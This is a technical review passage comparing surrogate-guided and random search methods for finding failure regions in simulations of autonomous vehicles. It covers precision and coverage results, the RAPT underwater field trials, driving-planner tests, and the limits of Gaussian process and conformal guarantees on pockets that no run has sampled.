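| | Sobol sequence | LOLA-Voronoi | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
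| Precision after 3,000 runs | 3.46% | 4.22% | 7.43% | 12.17% |
| Coverage after 3,000 runs | 1.31% | 1.53% | 2.64% | 4.65% |
| Runs to convergence | 26,200 | not given | 21,300 | 12,100 |
| Computing time | 0.2 s | 246 s | 33 s | 2 s |

The Gaussian process placed about twice as many runs near the boundary as the Sobol sequence, and the nearest-neighbour search placed three and a half times as many. The Gaussian process probably placed fewer than the nearest-neighbour search because it fits a slope where the function has a step, so the area it treats as steep is wider than the boundary. The nearest-neighbour search doesn't fit a curve, so it doesn't blur the step in this way.

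Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Mullins's discussion suggests that convergence means covering roughly 90% of the boundary. But a Sobol sequence places the same share of its runs near the boundary throughout, so if 3,000 runs covered 1.31%, 26,200 runs could cover at most about 11%. Either convergence is defined by a looser measure of coverage, or one set of figures is wrong.

The results for the two functions with two parameters need even more caution. One function has peaks, valleys and cliffs, and the other has only flat plates. Yet the Sobol sequence, the Gaussian process and the nearest-neighbour search each have the same precision on both functions (6.4%, 11.6% and 19.2%), and nearly identical coverage and computing times. The match may be a copying error.

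The numbers of runs to convergence do differ between those two functions, so these numbers may be sound. On the flat plates, which have two parameters, the Sobol sequence needed 1,100 runs, the Gaussian process 600 and the nearest-neighbour search 500. The Gaussian process needed 45% fewer runs than the Sobol sequence with two parameters, but only 19% fewer with three. The nearest-neighbour search needed a little under half as many runs as the Sobol sequence in both cases.

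Mullins also tested how random results affect the nearest-neighbour search. When he blurred the boundaries between the plates, the search gradually lost its advantage and sampled no better than a Sobol sequence once the blur's standard deviation reached 0.35. He then made a fixed proportion of runs, anywhere in the space, return a wrong result. The search's performance dropped steeply as that proportion rose to 10%, but it still did better than the Sobol sequence. Each wrong result looks like a small pocket, so the search uses more runs around it. A tester can avoid some of these wasted runs by repeating an isolated failure before the search samples near it.

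### Parameters that do not matter

A mission with many parameters usually has some that hardly affect the result. Mullins tested how such parameters affect a search by adding up to ten irrelevant ones to the three-parameter stepped function and giving each search 10,000 runs. The nearest-neighbour search soon did no better than a Sobol sequence, and its precision fell by about 90%. Two runs can have the same values for the three parameters that matter but differ so much in the other ten that the search no longer treats them as neighbours.

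His remedy is sensitivity scaling. The software fits a classification tree to the completed runs, calculates how much each parameter helps to predict the result, and multiplies each parameter by this importance before measuring distances between runs. Irrelevant parameters then add almost nothing to the distance. With this change, precision fell by only about 15%.

Scaling also helps when different outputs depend on different parameters. Mullins combined four two-parameter functions into one system with eight parameters and four outputs. The plain nearest-neighbour search did much worse when it searched for all four outputs at once, but the scaled version still did better than a Sobol sequence. The software calculates parameter importances separately for each output and averages the resulting values.

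Sensitivity scaling can misdirect the search because it estimates each input's importance from earlier runs. In the Toyota model described earlier, eight of the nine inputs have no effect until all eight conditions hold. A tree fitted to ordinary runs would assign those eight inputs no importance, and the search would stop deliberately spreading its runs across them. Sensitivity scaling makes it easier to trace a boundary that earlier runs have revealed, but it can make it harder to find a pocket of failures whose causes did not appear in those runs.

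### A mission with 18 parameters

For the large underwater mission described earlier, Mullins submitted a million scenarios from a Sobol sequence and another million from the scaled nearest-neighbour search. After he removed invalid scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, 850,000 Sobol runs and 883,000 search runs remained.

Nobody knows where this mission's true boundaries are, so Mullins could not calculate precision or coverage. He paired neighbouring scenarios that had different performance modes and measured how far apart they were. Pairs from the scaled search were about 10% closer together on average, and between 4% and 8% closer for each type of boundary. The share of samples on the most common type fell by 20%, while the shares on the five rarer types grew by at least half.

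A 10% gain is larger than it looks, because a tester would need about 6.7 times as many runs to bring them 10% closer together in an evenly filled space with 18 parameters. A gain of 4% to 8% corresponds to between 2 and 4.5 times as many runs. These figures assume that all 18 parameters matter equally. If only six matter, a 10% gain corresponds to less than twice as many runs.

Even so, the search remained very sparse. A grid of 883,000 scenarios would have just over two values per parameter, so the paired scenarios were often too different for an engineer to be sure what caused a change in behaviour.

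The comparison did not include a Gaussian process, because Mullins judged it too slow for so many parameters and runs. Doubling the number of runs makes a standard fit take about eight times as long. For 883,000 runs, the matrix K would have 780 billion entries and take up roughly 6 terabytes of memory. The local Gaussian processes described earlier avoid this problem by using only the nearest runs, but nobody tried them on this mission. The experiment is good evidence that adaptive search can help with 18 parameters, but it does not show whether a smooth surrogate would have done better or worse.

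### What the search missed before the field trials

In November 2017, the RAPT team ran scenarios from a simulated search on a small underwater vehicle at the naval test range at Keyport. They had first reduced the mission to 13 parameters. Sensitivity analysis had shown that three minor obstacles seldom changed the vehicle's behaviour, so the team removed them along with their six position parameters. This made the search more efficient, but it also meant the search could not find any rare failure involving those obstacles.

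About 123,000 simulated runs succeeded, most of them chosen by the adaptive search. The test range allowed only 24 runs in the water, so the team selected ten scenarios in five pairs. The two scenarios in each pair lay on opposite sides of a change in behaviour, such as abandoning a waypoint or returning to finish a survey.

Before the trials, Mullins generated about 2,000 small random variations of each selected scenario and simulated those too. Eight of the ten selected scenarios turned out to be much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated, with their estimated distances falling from between 0.25 and 0.34 to less than 0.08. Three of the five pairs also lay near boundaries that the main search had not found. In one place, a very small change in the length of the transmission window changed the number of completed survey areas from one to two or three.

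This is some of the clearest evidence of what a large adaptive search can miss. The missed regions were thin strips, and the extra runs found them because the tester already had a reason to look closely at those scenarios. The same number of extra runs spread over the whole space would probably have missed them again.

RAPT's search learned from two results, whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it stayed safe, so it concentrated its runs where those results changed. Many changes in behaviour affect neither result. Mullins warns that the search can even make such changes harder to find, because it moves runs away from them.

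He solves this by searching with the verdicts and examining the scores afterwards. RAPT stores 66 detailed measurements for each run in a tree, with mission and safety success at the top. A clustering program works down the tree, splitting each group of runs by the next level of measurements. In one set of 853,000 runs, it found 153 distinct kinds of result. The tester can then choose an interesting measurement and run a second search on it. Searching for changes in every measurement from the start would leave too few runs for each one.

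The trials confirmed many of the predicted behaviours, but not always where the simulation had predicted them. The team's tidal data bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle moved at a different speed than in the simulation. It behaved as though it had more time and a fuller battery. Two pairs of scenarios closely matched the predictions, though the weather allowed only one run of the second pair. In a third pair, the vehicle abandoned its waypoint as predicted but followed a different route. In the other two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the battery level or the transmission window.

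This suggests that testers should leave some distance between the two scenarios of a pair. But the team did not test scenarios chosen by a rival method in the water, so the trials do not show which surrogate is best.

### Regression against classification on simulators that jump

Betti and colleagues compared scores and verdicts more directly by fitting Gaussian processes to a simulator's numerical output and support vector machines to labels for whether that output exceeded a threshold. The Gaussian processes used a Matérn kernel, and the software adjusted the kernel's roughness and length-scales after every batch, so they were not an obviously weak baseline.

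The researchers judged each surrogate by its F1 score on a separate set of test scenarios. If the aim is to predict failures, the formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of failures that the surrogate correctly predicts, FP is the number of passes that it wrongly predicts as failures, and FN is the number of failures that it misses. If 1,000 of 10,000 test scenarios are failures, a surrogate that finds 950 of them and raises 50 false alarms has an F1 score of 1,900/2,000, or 0.95. Unlike overall accuracy, F1 leaves out the thousands of easy passes that the surrogate predicts correctly.

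Betti and colleagues also designed a new way to choose runs for the support vector machine. They treat the square of its decision function as the height of a landscape, so the estimated boundary lies along the floor of a valley. The software simulates a ball rolling through this valley without friction, so the ball keeps its momentum and travels a long way along the boundary instead of jittering around one spot. The software records 2,000 positions and picks a few that are far from each other and from existing runs. This adds about a minute of computing to a search of 200 runs.

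They used three simulators with abrupt changes:

| Simulator | Parameters | Maximum runs | Gaussian process | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk rolling between two wells | 3 | 250 | never reached 0.97 with the straddle rule | reached 0.97 and higher |
| Genetic switch | 4 | 250 | never reached 0.95 in any search | reached 0.99 in some searches |
| Water from a broken dam | 4 | 200 | struggled to reach acceptable accuracy | clearly more accurate |

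On the disk, the Gaussian process did well at first and then levelled off. On the genetic switch, it did much worse than the classifiers. The dam simulation measures how long a fast flow persists. This duration changes steeply near the threshold, so a smooth surrogate can have trouble with a steep slope as well as a true jump.

These results strongly favour verdicts over scores when the available score is discontinuous and the tester cares about a single threshold, but they are weaker evidence against scores in general. The disk's final position is a poor score because it hardly changes until the disk ends up in the other well. A measure of how narrowly the disk cleared the peak between the wells might have suited a Gaussian process much better. Betti and colleagues say that regression would be more efficient on the smooth functions they used to compare sampling methods. They did not test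 Gaussian process classification or a surrogate with varying smoothness, so the results do not show that a support vector machine is the best alternative.

The choice of runs mattered too. On wavy boundaries with two parameters, a common rule that always samples closest to the estimated boundary missed whole sections of the true one. When the boundary was moderately wavy, this rule did worse than evenly spread runs by one measure, the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either the true or the estimated boundary to the nearest point on the other. On the waviest boundary, evenly spread runs were the best choice early on, before the surrogate had a reasonable estimate of the boundary to refine.

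The rolling-ball method's advantage grew as the number of parameters rose from two to six. A rival method that picked well-spaced runs from 2,000 random candidates became unreliable with four or more parameters, because few candidates lay near the boundary. But the test covered no more than six parameters and used a boundary that was a single smooth surface.

The main limitation of Betti and colleagues' method for failure search is that it refines a boundary the initial runs have already revealed. They acknowledge that it is "not obvious why" the method would discover another. They also chose their wavy test functions so that each had only one connected boundary.

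### A driving function that fails in two ways

Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, counted how often a search missed a failure region altogether. They tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane road, varying the speeds of the two vehicles and the initial gap between them.

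A grid of 1,331 simulations showed two failure zones, each containing about 4% of the scenarios. In one, the car left the road while overtaking. In the other, the planner's solver, which calculates the car's path, found no valid path at the start. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel to either a continuous score, the car's greatest sideways displacement, or a discrete one, the solver's status code.

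They combined each score with two acquisition rules. Probability of improvement looks for scenarios likely to beat the worst result so far. Thompson sampling draws a random curve that is consistent with the completed runs, and tests the scenario where that curve is most dangerous. Every search began with 15 spread-out runs and could make up to 150 in total. The researchers repeated each combination ten times:

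| Acquisition rule | Score | Searches that missed a failure zone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | Continuous | 5 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | Discrete | 2 of 10 |
| Thompson sampling | Continuous | none reported |
| Thompson sampling | Discrete | none reported |

The difference between five misses and two is weak evidence in favour of discrete results, because the trials were so short. If seven misses fell at random among 20 searches, the split would be at least this uneven about 35% of the time.

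The two scores also measured different things. When the solver fails at the start, the car never moves, so the continuous score stays at 1.75 metres, the car's starting position. The planner's complete failure therefore scores as a perfectly safe drive. A search using this score could find the solver failures only by accident. It might have found them more easily with a continuous score that also measured how close the solver came to failing.

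Surprisingly, the discrete score probably did better than the continuous one because it gave the search less information to follow. Until a run hits the solver-failure zone, almost every run has the same status, so the surrogate is flat. Probability of improvement then depends only on the surrogate's uncertainty, so it chooses tests in the gaps between earlier runs. Awasthi and colleagues saw this in their plots. With the continuous score, the same rule found one dangerous area and kept testing close to it.

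Random testing would have been a useful baseline. If random scenarios fell into each zone as often as the grid's did, a tester would need about 25 runs on average to hit a given zone, and 37 to hit both. Fewer than 1% of 150-run random searches would miss a zone. The grid includes the extremes of every range, so it may exaggerate the size of zones in the corners. Even if both zones were half as large, only about one random search in ten would miss one, whereas half of the searches that used the continuous score with probability of improvement did.

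Awasthi and colleagues report that the median search needed fewer than 100 runs to find either zone, compared with 1,331 for the exhaustive grid. On these numbers, though, random testing might need no more runs than the search.

They then added the car's sideways starting position, wind and road friction, for a total of six parameters. In a new grid of 19,800 simulations, the car left the road in 31% of scenarios and the solver failed at the start in 3.6%. Thompson sampling with the continuous score quickly found scenarios where the car left the road, but one search took 472 runs to find a solver failure. Random testing would take about 28 runs on average if the 3.6% rate is representative. When the software alternated between the two scores, it found solver failures sooner and more consistently.

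This is a good reason to use several scores when a system can fail in several ways. It does not show whether scores or verdicts are better, because the gain came from including a measurement that detected the second kind of failure at all.

### How the measures treat a missed pocket

Most of these comparisons measure how well a search traces a boundary, and a good result can hide a missed pocket. Suppose the scenario space is a square with sides of 1. A circular failure region covers 10% of it and a circular pocket covers another 0.1%. A search maps the large region perfectly, places every run on its edge and never finds the pocket, whose far side is 0.5 away from the large region. The measures would then be:

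| Measure | Result | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Coverage | 91% | 100% |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.5 | 0 |

The pocket does not affect precision. F1 hardly changes, and the surrogate would meet even Betti and colleagues' strictest target of 0.99. Coverage falls more than F1 because a small circle has a long edge relative to its area. The Hausdorff distance changes a lot because it depends on the largest error anywhere.

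But coverage and the Hausdorff distance require knowing the true boundary, which is possible only for invented functions or simulators that need very little compute. Betti and colleagues reported only F1 on their three discontinuous simulators. RAPT's 18-parameter study measured the distance between neighbouring scenarios, which cannot reveal a pocket that contains no runs.

Awasthi and colleagues counted the searches that missed a zone, which is closer to what a tester needs to know. The Part-X trials on the F-16 also counted searches that found a failure, although near misses probably surrounded those failures. However, Awasthi and colleagues' zones were large, and they listed them using a grid with steps of 2 metres per second in speed and 5 metres in distance. The list would omit any zone that fitted between the grid points, so a search that missed such a zone would not have that miss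 counted.

A fairer comparison would place small failure regions at random positions, surround them with scenarios that the system passes by a wide margin, and count the runs each method needs to find its first failure. It would need random testing as a baseline and at least one version with as many parameters as a real mission.

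## Whether any surrogate can warn of a pocket it has not sampled

Suppose every run so far has passed, but a failure pocket lies in a gap between them. Defenders of surrogate-guided search expect the scores around most pockets to show some sign of the failure. Sceptics reply that without such a sign, a surrogate's confidence in the gap reflects only its assumptions. The sceptics' point is logically correct, but how often real pockets lack any sign is an empirical question.

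### Two vehicles with identical results

Suppose vehicle A passes in every scenario, and vehicle B scores the same except in one pocket, where it fails. A black-box surrogate uses only the scenarios already run and their scores. Until a run lands in the pocket, it therefore gives both vehicles the same mean and standard deviation, and the acquisition rule picks the same next scenario for both.

A surrogate that warned of B's pocket would therefore also warn of one in A, which has none. If two surrogates fitted to these runs differ in confidence, the difference comes from their assumptions, such as the length-scale or Part-X's assumption that the score is smooth within each region.

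In *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, Bull (2011) used this argument to prove a limit on every possible search. If a dip in the score could be in any of 2n non-overlapping places, a search with n runs can enter at most n of them, so at least half remain unsampled. Whatever rule the search follows, there is at least one place that it misses with a probability of 50% or more.

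Assuming that the score is smooth helps, because a narrow dip must then also be shallow. Bull proved that the deepest dip a search might still have missed after n runs shrinks in proportion to n^(−ν/d), where d is the number of parameters and ν is the kernel parameter that controls smoothness. With six parameters and ν = 5/2, halving that depth takes about 5.3 times as many runs. This limit doesn't apply to a score that jumps, so a pocket can be both very narrow and very deep.

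### What random runs can promise

If a pocket fills a share v of the scenario space, the chance that n independent, uniformly random runs all miss it is

(1 − v)ⁿ

| Share of the space, v | Chance that 1,000 runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The pocket in the last row spans a tenth of the range of each of six parameters. At one hour per run, three million runs would take a single computer about 340 years, or 1,000 computers about four months.

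These figures do not depend on the pocket's shape or position, or on how the score behaves around it. After 1,000 random runs that all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that failures fill less than about 0.3% of the space, but cannot say where they might be.

### When a surrogate does better

A surrogate can easily beat random runs if the score falls as scenarios get closer to the pocket. Suppose the six-parameter pocket lies inside a larger box that spans half of every parameter's range, and the score is already declining within that box. The box fills 1/64 of the space, so about 190 random runs have a 95% chance of landing in it at least once. The surrogate can then use the falling score to guide later runs to the pocket, as Part-X probably did in the F-16 tests.

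*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) gives similar evidence for driving systems. Its method runs a guided search for hazardous scenarios, then uses the completed runs to outline the hazardous regions. In a test with four parameters, outlines based on random runs scored 0.029 on a version of the F2 measure, where 1 is perfect, because the random search found almost no hazardous scenarios. Outlines based on the guided search were noticeably better.

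### When confidence keeps runs away

A surrogate can also do worse than random runs. Yarotsky (2011) proved this in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* for a search for the lowest score on a line from −1 to 1. The acquisition rule was expected improvement, which picks the scenario with the largest average gain over the lowest score so far. The score formed one smooth valley, and the first run was at the bottom, at 0. The next runs were at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036. The seventh was within 0.00001 of the first, and later runs were even closer.

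The squared-exponential kernel causes this behaviour. Under this kernel, the score is so smooth that runs packed into one tiny area can, in theory, determine it everywhere. The predicted uncertainty therefore shrinks towards zero even far from any run. If the vehicle failed between 0.3 and 0.6, that pocket would fill 15% of the line, but this search would apparently never enter it. Random testing would find it in about seven runs on average.

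Yarotsky acknowledges that real searches have more parameters and may end long before this happens, and recommends rougher kernels such as the Matérn family. But Bull showed that these can fail too when the software fits the kernel's overall variance by maximum likelihood. The estimate shrinks as runs accumulate, so the search underestimates its uncertainty. For some smooth functions, it is almost certain never to get close to the minimum. Bull's example is flat over whole intervals, much like the scores of a vehicle that passes comfortably in most scenarios.

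Vazquez and Bect (2007) show in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* that, with a suitable fixed kernel and a score that belongs to the kernel's function space, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to every scenario. It would therefore enter any pocket. But a score that jumps does not belong to that space, and the search may need far more tests than the tester's budget allows.

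Reserving some runs for random testing can reveal a pocket the surrogate misses, but it may take many runs. If a tenth of all runs are random, it takes about 30,000 runs in total to have a 95% chance of hitting a pocket that fills 0.1% of the space. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture of random and surrogate-guided sampling, with one setting that controls how strongly the surrogate guides the sampling.

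The guided part can also sample more widely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) used a test function with three failure regions and an abrupt change near the third. A sampler that rarely tried distant scenarios missed the third region and gave a biased estimate of the failure rate. One that tried them more often did much better.

### Searches that missed a whole failure region

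Structural engineers use similar searches to estimate how often a bridge or frame will fail. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how often these searches miss one of several separate failure regions. Each of three test functions had four regions. All the searches used the same kind of Gaussian process and the same starting runs, but they looked for the next run in different ways. One climbed the acquisition rule's slope from several starting points, and another chose from a fixed pool of at least a million random scenarios. The table shows how many of 20 searches never sampled at least one region:

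| Test function | Parameters | Slope-climbing search | Pool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch | 2 | 19 | 3 |
| Four-branch, second version | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Series system | 20 | 14 | 1 |

The two searches also used different acquisition rules, which may explain part of the gap. But on two of the functions, a swarm search still missed regions less often than the slope-climbing one when both used the same rule. How a search looks for its next run can therefore matter as much as the surrogate. Choosing runs in batches of four or eight also helped, because it spread them out.

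Each search also estimated the error in its failure rate, and stopped early if that estimate was 2% or less twice in a row. In 198 of 1,660 searches, the final estimate for at least one region was less than half the true value. All 198 underestimated the overall failure rate, and 17 of them had stopped early even though their estimates were 11% to 62% too low.

The other 181 used up their budget without meeting the stopping rule, so the surrogate's own error estimate did not give false reassurance in most of the bad cases. But 992 of the 1,462 searches that had estimated every region reasonably well also ran out of budget. About 15% of the searches that ran out of budget had badly underestimated a region, compared with 3.5% of those that stopped early. Meeting the rule was mildly reassuring, but it did not prove that the search had found everything.

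Yeh's functions were smooth, and each region had its own function, which approached the failure threshold gradually. Isolated pockets should be harder to find. The experiment included no purely random search, so it does not show whether any of the searches did worse than random testing.

If a surrogate rates a pocket of failures as safe, running it on millions more scenarios would not correct the underestimated failure rate, because it would repeat the mistake for every sample that falls in the pocket. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) splits the error in a surrogate-based failure rate into sampling error and error from scenarios that the surrogate misclassifies. More samples reduce only the sampling error.

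Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that failure-rate estimates for black-box systems can be dangerously low without any diagnostic sign. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) avoids this by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as severe in all parameters also fails. Under that assumption, the method can give a failure rate that is safe to rely on. A pocket of failures surrounded by passes breaks the assumption, because making a failing scenario more severe eventually produces one that passes.

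### What the stated confidence refers to

If a tester drew random functions from a Gaussian process's kernel and kept only those that matched every completed run, 95% of them would fall inside the model's 95% band at a given scenario. The real vehicle has only one response there, so a single result cannot show whether 95% was the right figure.

Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, measure the share of randomly drawn scenarios whose scores fall inside the surrogate's prediction bands, which a tester can check. In one example, they fitted a Gaussian process to 150 runs of a standard test function and checked it on 1,500 new ones. Fitting the kernel by maximum likelihood gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated uncertainty.

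### Conformal inference

Conformal inference gives an interval with a guaranteed success rate, even if the kernel is wrong. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, combined it with surrogates to label regions of scenario space as safe or unsafe. For a permitted error rate ε, their method works as follows:

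1. The tester draws m scenarios independently from a chosen distribution and runs them.
2. The software splits the runs at random into two equal halves.
3. It fits a surrogate to the first half.
4. It predicts each score in the second half and records the size of the error.
5. It sorts these m/2 errors and takes the one in position (m/2 + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this error d.
6. For any new scenario, the interval is the predicted score plus or minus d.
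7. If the lowest predicted score in the region minus d is above zero, the region is safe. If the highest plus d is below zero, it is unsafe. Otherwise, the software splits the region and repeats the process with new runs in each part.

With 100 runs and ε = 5%, d is the 49th smallest of 50 errors. A new scenario's error is equally likely to fall at any rank among those 50, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than d. This holds for any surrogate, provided the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the others. Runs chosen by an acquisition rule do not meet this condition, so the tester needs separate random runs.

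The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it can hold even if every prediction in a pocket is wrong. In the worked example, the score is 1 along a line except in a pocket that fills 4% of it. Suppose the first 50 runs all pass, and one of the next 50 lands in the pocket and scores −1. The surrogate predicts 1 everywhere, so 49 of its errors on the second 50 runs are zero and one is 2. The method uses the 49th smallest error, which is zero, so it labels the whole line safe even though one run failed. The label still meets the guarantee because 96% of the line passes.

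Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the same problem in medicine. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), on surrogates in particle physics, also notes that average coverage does not reveal local failures.

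A space labelled "safe" can still contain unsafe cases, as one of Fan and colleagues' own tests shows. They simulated an artificial pancreas for a patient who eats several meals a day, varying the time and size of each meal. With four meals, the method labelled the entire space safe at the 95% level, but a reference calculation found that 4.7% was unsafe, which is within the permitted error. With five meals, it again labelled everything safe, although 6.6% was unsafe.

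Fan and colleagues used only ten runs per region for the five-meal tests, too few for the result to count as a failure of conformal inference itself. Ten runs leave five errors to sort, but the formula requires the sixth smallest. Under the convention that Barber and colleagues use, the interval is then infinite and the region cannot be labelled safe. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, or 38 runs if half are used for fitting.

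A stricter error rate can extend the guarantee to small regions, but it requires much more data. For at least 95% coverage in every region that fills 0.1% of the space or more, the tester can set ε to 5% of 0.1%, or 0.005%. A finite interval then needs 19,999 errors to sort, whereas about 3,000 random runs would have a 95% chance of hitting a pocket of 0.1% directly. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. They also explain that a useful guarantee for each individual scenario is impossible because, without assuming smoothness, nobody can rule out a jump at exactly that scenario.

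### Checks on a confident surrogate

The most direct way to check a surrogate is to predict the scores of new random runs before carrying them out. Testing it on the runs it was fitted to is useless if the simulator has no randomness, because the fitted curve passes through every score. Pion and Vazquez point out that this always gives a coverage of 100%. Leaving out one run at a time avoids this problem but introduces bias, because the same data are used for both fitting and checking.

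With 100 new runs, a tester can easily find that the bands are much too narrow across most of the space. But these runs have only about a 10% chance of hitting a pocket that fills 0.1% of the space. If one does, the bands may still cover 99% of the runs, so the tester should also check the largest error, measured in standard deviations. In the worked example, a single run in the pocket would show that the surrogate's bands are too narrow there.

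Refitting with a shorter length-scale shows how much of the confidence came from the kernel. In the worked example, it raises the uncertainty in the pocket, but also in the middle of every other gap. The check therefore shows that the runs have not ruled out a pocket, but not where one might be. With six parameters, the check may leave almost no scenarios that the tester can call safe. After 1,000 evenly spread runs, a typical scenario is about a quarter of a parameter's range from the nearest run, or five length-scales if the length-scale is 0.05.

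Comparing different kinds of surrogate is also useful once a run has failed, because one surrogate may smooth over the failure while another outlines it. Scenarios where the two disagree are good candidates for the next run. But if every run has passed with the same score, a Gaussian process, a treed model and a support vector machine will all predict a pass everywhere. Their agreement adds little evidence that untested scenarios are safe, since all three learned from the same runs.

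Only outside information can distinguish vehicle A from vehicle B before a run lands in the pocket. A mode-guided search gets it from the vehicle's switching conditions. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gets it from a program's code, dividing the possible inputs according to the program's branches. A solver settles some of these regions by logic, and random runs estimate the failure rate in others. The method's interval for the overall failure rate includes a separate allowance for regions that neither has resolved, so an untested region widens the interval. A Gaussian process with a long length-scale may instead assign that region a failure probability near zero.

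### An experiment on real faults

A black-box surrogate is built only from test results, so it cannot distinguish two vehicles whose results are identical. An experiment could still show whether the scores around real pockets usually give enough warning for a surrogate to beat random testing.

Researchers could collect 30 known faults in autonomy software, each confined to a small pocket, along with the repaired versions. For each fault, they would give every surrogate the same set of runs, none of them in the pocket. Each surrogate would then rank all scenarios in the space by how urgently they need testing. If the rankings were uninformative, an average of three of the 30 pockets would fall in the top tenth. Seven or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

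Repeating the test on the repaired software would show where any success came from. If the repair changed nothing outside the pocket, the surrogate would give the same ranking for both versions, and a high rank for the pocket would reflect the surrogate's assumptions or luck. If the ranking changed, the fault had affected the surrounding scores, so those scores contained evidence of it.

The faults used to test this should come from accidents, code reviews or very large random test campaigns, because the faults that surrogate-guided searches have already found are probably those with warning signs in nearby test results.
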